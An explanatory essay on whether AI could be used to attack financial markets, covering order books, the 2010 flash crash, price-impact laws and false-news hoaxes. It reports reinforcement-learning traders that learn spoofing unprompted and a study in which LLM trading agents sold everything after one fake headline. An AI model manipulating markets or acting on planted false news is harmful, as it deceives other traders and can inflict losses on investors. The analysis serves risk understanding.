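# Could AI Be Used to Attack Financial and Commodity Markets?

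## What is a deliberate attack on a market, and what could AI add to one?

Financial and commodity markets are where people buy and sell shares, bonds and currencies, or oil, grain and metal. Almost all of these markets are now electronic. Their prices matter even to people who never trade. A bank checks a share price before lending against the shares, and a flour mill checks the price of wheat before deciding how much to buy. A deliberate attack on a market is an attempt to push prices away from where ordinary buying and selling would put them, or to stop trading altogether.

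Economic warfare and market manipulation overlap only partly. *Economic warfare* is deliberate harm to another country's economy, usually through sanctions or blockades, to weaken or coerce it. *Market manipulation* is trading or spreading information to create a false price, and most of it has nothing to do with war. The typical manipulator owns shares in a small company, talks them up and sells. A navy that blocks a strait to drive up the price of oil is not manipulating the market in this sense, because the oil really is scarcer and the higher price reflects that. A hacker who shuts down an exchange is not manipulating the market either, because the shutdown doesn't create a price.

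The aims behind an attack also differ, and people often confuse them. Someone who wants profit has to bet on the price move. The usual way to bet on a fall is *short selling*, which means selling a borrowed asset and buying it back later, ideally at a lower price. A trader who borrows 1,000 shares, sells them at $100, buys them back at $98 and returns them keeps $2,000, less the lender's fee. This attacker needs the market to keep working, because someone has to take the other side of the trades and pay, and needs the attack to go unnoticed.

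Coercion, by contrast, requires the target to know, or at least strongly suspect, who is hurting it, and to believe that the pain will stop if it gives in. Britain gave in in 1956, when Washington withheld support for the pound until British troops left Suez. An attacker who wants disorder has the fewest constraints. It can lose money, stay silent and never place a trade, so looking for whoever profited that day won't identify the attacker. Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, groups several aims together in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Market Misconduct*, warning that rogue states could use AI for illicit gain, to damage rival economies or to hurt foreign leaders politically. One state may want all of these, but each calls for a different kind of attack.

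### How a price forms, and how one order can move it

Most exchanges use an *order book*, a list of standing offers to buy and sell, with their prices and sizes. Here is a made-up example for the shares of a small company.

| Price | Shares that buyers want | Shares that sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $100.20 | | 500 |
| $100.10 | | 300 |
| $100.00 | 200 | |
| $99.90 | 300 | |
| $99.50 | 500 | |
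| $98.00 | 1,000 | |

Nothing trades yet, because the highest price any buyer will pay is $100.00 and the lowest any seller will accept is $100.10. Then someone sends an order to sell 1,500 shares immediately, at whatever price buyers are offering. The exchange's computer matches it with the buyers' orders, starting with the highest price. It sells 200 shares at $100.00, 300 at $99.90, 500 at $99.50, and the last 500 at $98.00. The latest price on everyone's screen has instantly fallen 2% to $98.00, although nobody has learned anything new about the company.

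That 2% is the order's *price impact*, the change in price that a trade itself causes. Because of it, the seller receives $148,720 (about $99.15 a share) instead of the $150,000 that the top price would have brought. The size of the impact depends on *liquidity*, meaning how much people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. If ten times as many buyers had been waiting at every price, the whole order would have sold at $100.00. With a tenth as many, the buyers on the list would have taken only 200 shares in total, leaving the rest of the order unsold.

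A small sale can tempt an attacker because it can greatly reduce a company's value on paper. Suppose the company has 10 million shares. People value all of them at the latest price, so a sale worth less than $150,000 that lowers the price from $100 to $98 takes $20 million off that value. The other shareholders have sold nothing, though, and a buyer who thought the shares were worth $100 a minute ago will probably see a bargain at $98 and put in a new bid. Traders and their programs also watch the order book, so an order can move the price without being filled. *Spoofing* is placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply and demand.

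Much commodity trading is in *futures contracts*, which are agreements to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. They trade on exchanges much as shares do. A contract for 1,000 barrels of oil at $80 is worth $80,000, but the buyer puts down only a deposit against possible losses, called *margin*, of perhaps $8,000. If oil drops to $76, the buyer has lost $4,000, half the deposit, and will probably get a demand for more cash, often due the same day. If the buyer cannot pay, the broker sells the contract into the order book at whatever price it can get.

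A *clearing house* stands between buyer and seller and guarantees that trades are completed. It collects the margin. If one side goes bust, it pays the other from the bankrupt firm's deposit and then, if that runs out, from a fund its member firms have paid into.

### When a price fall does lasting harm

A *flash crash* is a very large price fall that happens and mostly reverses within minutes. In the best-known one, in May 2010, American shares lost close to a trillion dollars and regained most of it the same afternoon. People who sold at the bottom lost money, but most others were largely unaffected. A fall does lasting damage only if something happens while the price is down that the recovery doesn't reverse, and there are roughly four ways this can happen.

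Forced sales are the quickest. In the order book example, the price has just hit $98.00 and buyers for only 500 shares remain. A fund that bought its shares with borrowed money now gets a margin call from its lender and has to sell 1,500 of them. There are not enough buyers left, so the price falls further and triggers the next margin call. The attacker no longer has to sell for the price to keep falling.

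Price swings can also bankrupt trading firms. Margin calls come due within hours, so a firm can fail before prices recover, and the recovery won't revive it. Its creditors then take losses, and in a bad enough case so do the other members of the clearing house. The clearing house can add to the strain just by doing its job. When prices swing, it asks all its members for bigger deposits at once, so healthy firms have to find cash too.

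The harm from lost confidence is slower and harder to measure. The professional firms whose bids fill the order book withdraw them when they can't tell whether a price is real. That leaves less liquidity, so the next order moves the price further. If the doubt lasts, investors demand a higher return to hold the asset, and companies or governments pay more to raise money.

Attacks on commodity markets can also work through physical shortages. A sharp rise in the price of wheat can lead importers to hoard and governments to ban exports, which leaves less wheat to buy, whatever caused the rise. Alternatively, an attacker could cut the supply first, which would push up the price.

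So weakening a country through a market is much harder than making money from one, because it requires at least one of these channels to open. An attacker who only wants money needs none of them, since two minutes of a false price is enough to close a bet at a profit.

### Four roles for AI

AI could play the role of *writer of false information*. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Lin worries about "financial deepfakes", convincing images, documents, video and audio of companies and their executives that almost anyone can now make with cheap tools. Forgery is old, but AI makes it cheaper and better, and lets one person put out more versions in an afternoon. AI helps much less with reaching an audience. The forgery still has to appear somewhere that traders pay attention to, and affect their trading before the company denies it.

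AI could be a trader that learns to manipulate. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions and keeps those that earn the most reward. If the reward is profit, and the other programs in the market react to every order they see, the program may learn to make money by placing orders and later cancelling them. That would be spoofing, even though nobody told it to spoof. This case also fits poorly with the definition of manipulation, which depends on purpose. A saboteur who deliberately trains such a program has that purpose, but a firm that asked only for profit perhaps does not. Lin points out that the firm's own staff may be unable to explain how the program gets its results.

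A third possibility is the *hacking tool*, which attacks the computers that run the order book, or the banks and brokers connected to it, instead of placing orders. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, called this her "most proximate" concern for financial stability, ahead of anything AI might do as a trader. AI is finding software flaws in large numbers, and once a fix is public, criminals can work backwards from it to the flaw and attack whoever has been slow to install it. She added that models anyone can download may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months, and that people can break their safeguards. She advised the authorities to treat it as more likely that several firms will go down at once.

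AI could also be the victim of an attack. An *AI trading agent* is a system built on a language model that reads information and decides trades itself, so false information can mislead it. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Wang and Saxena, computer scientists at Texas A&M University, gave three commercial language models a holding in a share and then showed them a single fake headline. All three sold everything. They did the same when shown a fake press release from a real case, which cost the network-equipment maker Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes in 2000. The researchers then built a simulated market filled with agents that decide the way those models did. With 400 agents, one headline crashed the market in every run. The mechanism is the same as for the 1,500-share order described earlier, except that hundreds of sellers sent their orders at almost the same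 time.

A simulation like that can't settle how real markets would behave, because its agents were close copies of one another and nobody checked their orders. Similarity between agents is still a reasonable concern, since many real ones run on the same few models. Breeden also warned that agents which respond alike to the same trigger could amplify a fall. An attacker could exploit this without any AI of their own by posting a false story. AI can also fill both roles, with one model writing the false headline and another trading on it.

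### How much trading AI does now

*AI in Trading* (February 2026) is the best account of how large firms use AI to trade. It is a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body that sets standards for wholesale markets. Based on talks with the board's members, it reports that AI mostly does small jobs within larger trading systems, forecasting prices or estimating liquidity, while older kinds of code place the orders. Simple limits outside the AI, such as a maximum order size, restrict what goes to the market. No system was fully autonomous, and as far as the board knew, nobody was using generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, to trade directly.

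Breeden cited this review as her evidence when she said in June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, so her statement and the review are a single piece of evidence. The review is also the industry's own account of itself, and it finds no clear need for separate AI rules.

A survey by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which oversees the EU's markets, supports this. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) covers 728 replies from firms surveyed in the third quarter of 2025. The replies listed 836 uses of AI, about half of them still in development or testing. Most were office work such as drafting, summarising and translation. Ten were algorithmic trading and three were high-frequency trading, in which computers trade in fractions of a second. Firms described 5% of the uses as highly autonomous.

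Those numbers probably understate AI use, because large firms are furthest along with AI and only 12% of replies came from firms with more than 250 staff. More than two-fifths of replies came from Portugal and Malta, and only eight came from the Netherlands, home to several of Europe's biggest electronic trading firms.

The survey is also more than a year old, and regulators don't seem to expect its findings to hold. The Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee in April 2026 that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly", because financial firms increasingly intend to use advanced AI. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), published by the Dutch markets regulator the same month, describes AI as already reshaping every stage of trading and adding to existing threats to market integrity.

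Small investors have moved faster than the institutions. In May 2026 the American online broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents that could trade for them. By late September, Robinhood (2026) reported, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for these agents, which were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account, but the tools include market-data lookups, so the figure is a poor measure of how often the agents trade. Each agent can use only the money in its own account, and the customer must approve every trade unless they turn that setting off. Robinhood also announced agents built into its own app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that these would run on a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models.

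Agent accounts still hold little money. According to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of Robinhood's October earnings call, they held just over $250 million of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. That is about 0.06% of the total, and perhaps $1,700 an account. If all those agents sold everything in the same minute, they would barely affect the market for Apple's shares. Wang and Saxena worry more about small companies' shares, where even a fraction of these accounts, acting together, could be trading against an order book not much longer than the one in the table above.

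## Could someone crash a market by trading alone?

In the made-up order book above, a sale of 1,500 shares pushed a small company's price down 2%. The market for shares in large American companies is far bigger, and nobody is known to have crashed it on purpose just by selling. But on 6 May 2010, an investor accidentally helped set off a crash there with one large sale and a badly chosen computer program. Regulators later reconstructed the afternoon almost second by second from trading records. Their account is the best available evidence on whether an attacker with enough money could do the same deliberately.

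### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The investor was selling *E-mini* futures, whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each contract represented about $55,000 of shares that day. E-minis trade electronically on CME Group's exchange in Chicago, and their dollar trading volume is higher than that of any other product tied to an American share index.

Before the sale began, investors already feared that Greece would default on its debts, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Offers to buy in the E-mini order book had also fallen, from about $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by early afternoon. These figures come from the official report of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash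 crash, say regulators* quotes at length.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its large share portfolio against further falls. It used a program that sold at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. The fund had sold as many contracts before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account, and that sale took more than five hours, according to the passage of the report that the economist Donald Marron reprints in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010).

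High-frequency traders were among the first to buy. They trade very large amounts but try never to hold much, so after building up about 3,300 contracts, they sold 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. This buying and reselling raised trading volume. The fund's program set its selling pace by volume alone, so it sold faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. The price fell about 3% in those three minutes.

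Then, in the worst 15 seconds, high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth among themselves, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. They traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The price fell another 1.7%. By 2:45:28, only about $58 million of offers to buy remained in the order book, less than 1% of that morning's level.

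At that moment the exchange's computer paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to climb, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 by 2:51. More than half of the sale that regulators blamed for the crash therefore took place while the price was recovering.

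Ordinary shares had a separate crisis. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell them had programs that stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and staff then had to decide whether to restart. Some suspected that the data were wrong. Others feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, or worried that exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with only one side of a deal. So many firms withdrew at once that some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. That evening, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Still, over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold at prices within 10% of their 2:40 level.

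### How much of the crash one sale explains

Some disputed that the fund was to blame. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the fund's order made up only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day, and less than 9% of trading while it ran. The exchange had an interest in defending its market, but the figures are right. Many people blamed the high-frequency traders instead. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing the E-mini market that day.

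*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, has the best evidence on the fast traders. It uses records of every E-mini trade, including the accounts on each side, to identify the 16 busiest accounts that bought and sold all day without building up a position. Over four days, including 6 May, these accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. About 180 slower firms doing similar work together never held more than 1,500. So the firms that step in when buyers and sellers don't arrive at the same time could absorb fewer than 6,000 contracts, and the order they faced was for 75,000.

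The fast traders behaved as prices fell just as they had on the three calm days before. In any given second, they tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it dropped. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an early draft of the same work, concluded that the fast traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling made it worse. The same behavior can do more harm in a crash because a firm that sells when the price ticks down does little harm while plenty of others are buying, and a lot when few are.

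Traders absorbed most of the excess selling by buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares at the same moment, hoping to profit from the price difference. Their share sales spread the fall from one futures contract in Chicago to the share market in New York within minutes.

The strongest reason to doubt that size alone caused the crash comes from the regulators' own report. In the 12 months before the crash, two other selling programs, one of them run by the same fund, each sold at least as many E-minis in a day without causing a crash.

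### Treasuries in 2014 and sterling in 2016

Similar price swings have happened since in two other markets that people think of as very liquid. On the morning of 15 October 2014, the price of ten-year US government bonds, known as Treasuries, shot up and fell back within about 12 minutes, with no news to explain it. Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar and quickly regained much of it.

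Official inquiries into both events found a combination of causes and no single culprit. Liquidity was thin before the price moved, computers did much of the trading, and most of the move was over within minutes. The hour mattered a great deal in sterling's case, because few traders in London or New York were working. Kirilenko and colleagues thought that events like these might be part of a "new normal" in automated markets.

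Nobody identified a seller comparable to the 2010 fund in either case. If a market can fall 9% without a giant order, a modest order might sometimes be enough to cause a crash, but nobody can say in advance when, which is a problem for both attackers and the authorities. The lack of an identified large trader also makes such episodes harder to study. Kyle and Obizhaeva's *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (2023), the most ambitious attempt to explain crashes by the size of the selling, had to leave out the Treasury episode because there were no data on how much the traders behind it bought.

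### What a sale normally does to a price

Large investors need to know how far their own trades will move the price, so researchers have studied the question for decades. The usual answer is the *square-root law*:

ΔP/P ≈ Y · σ · √(Q/V)

Here ΔP/P is the change in price as a fraction of the price, and Q is the total amount the investor trades, usually split into many small orders. V is the amount the whole market trades in a day. The *volatility*, σ, is roughly the size of the price's ordinary daily move, and Y is a number close to 1 that researchers estimate from data. If a share typically moves 2% a day, an investor who sells a quarter of a normal day's volume should push the price down by about 2% × √0.25, which is 1%. To double that fall, the investor has to sell four times as much.

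The law has held up well. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024) surveyed every stock on the Tokyo exchange and found strong evidence for the square root across all of them. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (June 2026) tested the law on 178 days of trading in Apple's shares. The data did not show which investor had placed each order, so the study had to reconstruct the large trades from the anonymous record. It found that the square root fitted better than a straight line. It then assumed the square root when estimating Y, which came out at 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias.

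In *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026) describe the law as among the most robust regularities in the study of trading, although researchers still argue about why it holds. The three work at Capital Fund Management, a French hedge fund whose own trades are part of the evidence. Oddly, and importantly for crashes, trading speed has little effect on how far the price moves, within the usual range of speeds. An investor who trades at 1% of the market's volume moves the price about as far as one who trades the same amount ten times more slowly.

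The fund's order in 2010 was 1.3% of the E-minis traded that day, and the square root of 0.013 is about 0.114. Volatility in the month before was 1.07% a day, so with Y at 1, the law gives a predicted fall of about 0.12%. The price actually fell 5.12% between 2:40 and 2:45, roughly forty times as much.

The crash itself inflated the day's volume, so it may be fairer to compare the order with the average daily volume earlier that week, which was 2.4 million contracts. That raises the prediction only to 0.19%. Doubling the assumed volatility, because the market was already unsettled that day, still leaves the prediction under 0.4%.

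Kyle and Obizhaeva think the law is wrong for giant markets. In their theory, time should be measured in trading decisions instead of hours, and these come about 225 times faster in the American share market as a whole than in a typical single share. Selling 5% of a day's volume in index futures is then like selling 5% of a share's daily volume every day for 225 days. They also assume that impact grows in proportion to the amount sold, not to its square root. They tested the theory on five crashes with published figures for the amount sold.

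| Crash | Amount sold, as a share of a normal day's trading | Actual fall | Square-root law | Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1929 | 265% | 25% | 3.2% | 46.4% |
| October 1987 | 67% | 32% | 1.1% | 16.8% |
| George Soros's sale, October 1987 | 2.3% | 22% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| Société Générale's sale, January 2008 | 28% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 10.8% |
| May 2010 | 1.5% | 5.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

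The square-root law underestimates every price fall by a factor of at least seven. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula does much better on the big slow crashes and is almost exactly right for 2008, but it misses most of the fall in the two flash crashes. Five cases are too few to settle much, especially since researchers chose them because prices had collapsed. The table leaves out equally large sales that didn't lead to a crash, like the two before May 2010.

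### How much selling a 5% fall would take

The same formulas also give the amount an attacker would have to sell to push a large share index down 5% on an ordinary day. If the index typically moves 1% a day and Y is 1, the square root of Q/V has to equal 5, so Q has to be 25 times the whole market's daily volume. American shares and E-minis together traded about $292 billion a day in the spring of 2010, so the attacker would have had to sell about $7.3 trillion, roughly half the value of all American shares at the time. The lower values of Y from the Apple study would make the amount larger.

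That figure shouldn't be taken literally. Bouchaud and colleagues note that researchers typically see the law in trades of up to about a tenth of a day's volume, far less than 25 days' worth. Within that range the law is usable, and it implies that selling $29 billion in a day should lower the index by about 0.3%.

Scaling up Kyle and Obizhaeva's 2010 estimate gives a much smaller sum, about $37 billion, or an eighth of a day's trading. The two estimates differ by a factor of 200, which shows how little is known about selling on this scale. The lower figure is safer for judging the threat, and a case from 2008 offers it some support. Société Générale, a French bank, discovered that its trader Jérôme Kerviel had secretly built up a €50 billion bet on rising share prices. The bank sold the whole position over three days, and European shares fell more than 9%. However, there was other bad news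 that month, and the bank denied that its selling had caused the fall.

Even $37 billion is more than eight times what the fund sold in 2010, and the sum would be larger now because trading volumes have grown. Moving a smaller market takes far less selling. Citigroup's mistaken sale of about $1.4 billion of European shares in May 2022 briefly knocked 8% off Sweden's main index. By Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula, an attacker could push a mid-sized American share down 5% by selling roughly one day's normal volume, which might be tens of millions of dollars. A fall of that size could be enough for a swindler, but it would barely affect the wider economy.

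### Why the fall was forty times too big

Part of the answer is that many buyers had already left. The square-root law assumes that new buyers keep arriving as earlier ones fill their orders. In 2010 more than half of the E-mini order book had disappeared before the fund sold anything. Between 2:32 and 2:45 the fund sold about $1.9 billion, most of what the whole book had held at the start. Together, investors selling to reduce their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those buying to keep bought only about 50,000, according to the extracts from the official report that TraderPlanet published. The fund was the largest of these sellers, but more than half of the net selling came from others.

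Speed made the shortage worse. The fund sold about 15 times faster than the two earlier programs of the same size, and Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that very fast selling adds a temporary fall on top of the normal one. In the simplest version of their theory, the temporary part would be 15 times bigger too. Multiplying their 0.61% by 15 gives about 9%, which is too high but the right order of magnitude. This doesn't really contradict the finding that speed hardly matters, because that finding rests on investors who trade patiently, at perhaps 1% of the market's volume or less, while the fund was trading at 9% of volume.

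The other part is *feedback selling*, which means selling that a price fall itself causes. If every 1% fall makes other people sell enough to push the price down another 0.5%, that second fall causes a third of 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If every 1% causes another 0.9%, the total is 10%. If it causes another 1% or more, the fall doesn't stop on its own. By this rough calculation, feedback of about 0.88 would have turned Kyle and Obizhaeva's 0.6% into the 5% that happened. Nobody has measured the feedback that afternoon, and some of the gap must have come from missing buyers instead, but the calculation shows that a small difference in how other people react can matter more than the size of the original sale.

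In 2010 several feedback loops operated at once. The fund's program sold faster as volume rose, and its own selling helped raise the volume. Many small investors had left *stop-loss orders*, standing instructions to sell if a share falls below a chosen price, so falling prices triggered more sales. To keep their holdings small, fast traders sold when the price ticked down.

Falling prices also triggered more selling in older crashes. In 1987 many funds followed a strategy called portfolio insurance, selling more futures whenever prices fell. In 1929 the sellers were people who had bought shares with borrowed money and could not meet their margin calls. Kyle and Obizhaeva also cite a study by Tugkan Tuzun, which found that some funds that borrow to magnify returns on financial companies' shares were close to the tipping point in 2008 and 2009. A 1% fall would have made such funds sell about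 $1 billion, enough to push prices down roughly another 1%.

AI doesn't reduce the billions of dollars that an attacker needs for the first push, but it could change how other traders react to that push. The fund's program in 2010 followed a simple rule based on trading volume. Agents built on language models would react to far more than volume, and if many of them read a sudden fall as a reason to sell, the feedback would be stronger. Wang and Saxena's simulated agents behaved this way when they saw a fake headline. Agents that saw a bargain would buy instead, which would make a crash harder to start.

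### What an attacker could not control

Timing is the attacker's hardest problem. The same sale that went badly on 6 May had gone through without trouble before, and nobody, including the fund, predicted the different result. An attacker could do better than the fund by watching for thin order books and bad news, which are visible to anyone who trades. But markets usually get through such conditions without a crash, so an attacker would probably have to try several times, losing money each time and leaving a trail of large orders in the exchange's records. Quiet hours are predictable, as the sterling crash showed, but most of the people a midnight crash might frighten or bankrupt are asleep, and the price may be nearly back to normal when they wake.

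Prices also tend to recover. Price impact fades even after ordinary trades, and Bouchaud and colleagues describe the observed decay as heading towards zero. The impact of very fast sales fades faster. Kyle and Obizhaeva's explanation is that when someone sells in a great hurry, other traders assume that terrible news is about to break and stop buying. When no news arrives, they realise that the price is too low and buy, even if the seller hasn't finished. That fits 2010 well, when the price rose while the program sold its last 40,000 contracts. The five-second pause also helped by giving buyers time to come back.

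A quick recovery prevents most of the lasting harm a fall can do. In 2010 the price was almost back to normal in under half an hour, before most margin calls would have come due. Slower crashes leave more time for them. The selling in 2008 lasted three days, and before the public knew about the sale, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates by three-quarters of a percentage point in response to the worldwide plunge. That is about as close as a single seller has come to changing a government's policy. Yet most European share markets had largely recovered by the end of that week, and Kyle and Obizhaeva blame the recession that followed on the property bust. They expect crashes caused by one big sale to be short-lived, especially if the authorities respond sensibly.

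To make a profit, an attacker also has to buy the shares back. Selling 800 shares into the order book in the previous section brings in $79,820. The cheapest 800 shares on offer cost $80,130, so buying them back immediately loses $310 before fees. Large trades move the price against the attacker both when selling and when buying. The attacker makes money only if other people sell at lower prices before the attacker buys back, so the plan depends on the feedback.

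In theory there are exceptions, because when price impact is not proportional to the size of the trade, a trader can sometimes make money on average by buying and selling the same amount in a particular pattern. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) used computer methods to search for such patterns in a simulated market. None of the methods found one when prices were very volatile, because random price movements hid the effect of the trader's own orders.

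Sellers have lost heavily when their own orders moved the market. Three days after the 1987 crash, a large order drove index futures down by more than 20% at the opening, and prices recovered within minutes. The press identified the seller as George Soros, who later sued his broker over the trade, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business. Kyle and Obizhaeva estimate that Société Générale lost about €3 billion in 2008 because its own selling pushed prices down, out of a reported total loss of €6.3 billion. Most of that money went to the buyers, so an attacker who sells cheaply to crash a market also enriches whoever buys.

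A hostile government may be able to afford these sums. Suppose an attacker sold the 75,000 E-minis and then bought them back for an average of 25 points more, roughly half of the drop in those five minutes. Each point is worth $50 a contract, so the attacker would lose about $94 million. A government might well pay that to frighten an opponent for an afternoon, but it would have no assurance that the market would fall or that the fall would last.

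The attacker would also need a deposit. At the 10% margin in the earlier oil example, that is about $410 million to sell $4.1 billion of futures, and $3.7 billion to sell $37 billion. As the price recovers, the attacker will face margin calls, and a broker that doesn't get the money will close the position by buying, which would push the price up further. Brokers have reason to be careful with a new customer who wants to bet on that scale, because they bear the loss if the customer disappears. Waddell & Reed was an established fund protecting a $75 billion portfolio, and an attacker would have to look just as ordinary.

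## How far can false news move prices?

An attacker who can't afford to sell billions of dollars of futures could try to frighten other people into selling. By the square-root law, pushing a large share index down 1% on an ordinary day requires selling about as much as the whole market trades in a day. In April 2013, one false tweet caused a drop of the same size in about two minutes. News reaches all shareholders at once, and trading firms withdraw their bids when they are unsure, so the price can drop a long way before many shares have changed hands.

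### Four false stories

In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old Californian, faced a loss of nearly $100,000 because he had sold short 3,000 shares in Emulex, the network-equipment maker mentioned earlier, and the price had risen. He emailed a forged press release to Internet Wire, a distributor of company press releases where he had just left a job. It announced that Emulex's chief executive had resigned, that the company would restate its earnings and that the SEC was investigating. After news organisations republished it, the price fell from $103.94 to $43.00 in 16 minutes, according to the SEC (2001). Jakob made about $241,000. Other investors lost $110 million, according to the SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001).

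On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. KQED reported a Reuters estimate that the S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion in value. Oil prices also fell, and investors moved money into Treasuries.

Ten years later, on 22 May 2023, a picture of smoke beside the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on Twitter from an account with a paid verification badge. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) called this possibly the first time an AI-generated image had moved the market.

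On 7 April 2025, a false headline pushed prices up. President Trump had imposed steep tariffs a few days earlier. A television interviewer asked his adviser Kevin Hassett whether Trump would consider pausing them for 90 days, and Hassett replied that the president would decide. Within two hours, a headline was circulating on X that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. CNBC put it on screen, Reuters published it citing CNBC, and the White House denied it. Nobody has established whether someone invented the headline or garbled the interview.

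| False story | Most trusted source that carried it | Price move | Minutes to the low (or peak) | Minutes to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | Bloomberg News | Emulex down 59% ($2.2 billion) | 16 | Most of it the same day, after a trading halt |
| White House explosions, 2013 | AP's own account | Dow down 1% (S&P 500 down $136.5 billion) | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Accounts with paid badges | S&P 500 down 0.26% (roughly $90 billion) | 3 | 2 |
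| Tariff pause, 2025 | CNBC and Reuters | S&P 500 up roughly 6% ($2.4 trillion) | 10 | 23 |

The 2013 times come from a reposted news article, *Syrian hackers claim AP hack that tipped stock market by $136 billion* (2024). The 2023 times come from Fox Business' *Fake Pentagon explosion image goes viral on Twitter, sparking further AI concerns*, and the 2025 times come from Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, which quotes Dow Jones Market Data. The 2023 dollar figure and the 2025 percentage are rough conversions.

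People often quote a much larger loss for the Pentagon picture, and The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* puts it at $500 billion. The number seems to come from a post by the Kobeissi Letter, a market newsletter. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Image of Pentagon Explosion Caused Markets to Dip* (2023) reproduces the post, which described a 30-point fall and a "$500 billion market cap swing". Thirty points was about 0.7% of the index, or about $250 billion, so the newsletter probably added the fall and the rebound together. Fox Business timed a fall of only about 11 points.

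### What decides the size of the move

The Emulex hoax comes close to a natural experiment on how much a source's credibility matters, because the forged release went out twice. Internet Wire issued it at 9:30 a.m. in New York, and websites and message boards picked it up. Over the next 42 minutes the share price fell to $103, about 9% below the previous day's close. At 10:13 Bloomberg News sent much of the same text to trading desks around the world, and the price more than halved. This chronology comes from a case study published by Page (2002), an association of communications executives. Some of the later fall was probably self-reinforcing panic, but the timing is hard to explain without Bloomberg. Earlier in the year of the Emulex hoax, someone had posted a fake profit warning about Lucent, a far larger company, on a Yahoo message board and repeated it more than 20 times over two days.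 Lucent's shares fell less than 4%.

The tariff headline fits this pattern less well. The first account known to have posted it, at about 10:11, had just over 1,100 followers, according to Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025). Traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange were cheering a minute later. The headline reached "Walter Bloomberg" only after that. This account has more than 850,000 followers and copies headlines from Bloomberg's terminals, but has no connection with the company. The ten-minute rise had begun at 10:08, before the earliest known post. The person behind the small account claimed to have got the story from "trading desks", so it may already have been spreading by word of mouth. CNBC and Reuters certainly made the rise bigger, but they can't have started it.

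The mood of the market probably mattered more that morning. The S&P 500 had opened 4.7% down, and investors were desperate for this particular news. They had also judged its value about right, since the index rose 9.5% two days later when Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries other than China. The AP tweet also came at a bad moment, eight days after the Boston Marathon bombing. By contrast, an analyst quoted by VOA thought the dip in 2023 was small for such alarming news. *The ripple effect*, a statistical study of many more cases, likewise found that negative fake news does more damage when markets are uncertain and when few people trade the share.

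Prices seem able to stop falling without an official denial. In 2013, AP announced at 1:12 p.m. that hackers had taken over its account (Associated Press, 2013), but the Dow had stopped falling two minutes earlier. In 2023, the S&P 500 was back above its starting point by 10:11 a.m., but the local fire department didn't deny the explosion until 10:27. Traders could check the news themselves, since an explosion at the White House or the Pentagon would have been on every channel within a minute or two, and neither was.

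It is much harder to check what a president is thinking, and in 2025 the recovery took 23 minutes. Emulex's shares kept falling until Nasdaq halted trading. The company was in California, where executives began arriving at work at 7 a.m., and its chief executive reached Nasdaq at about the time the price hit its low. A claim that a company has faked its accounts is even harder to disprove. In 2018 a single false report alleged that Farmland Partners, an American property company, had made up most of its earnings. Its shares lost more than 40% in a day, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025). A company can deny such a story in minutes, but the denial proves little, because a company that had faked its accounts would also deny it.

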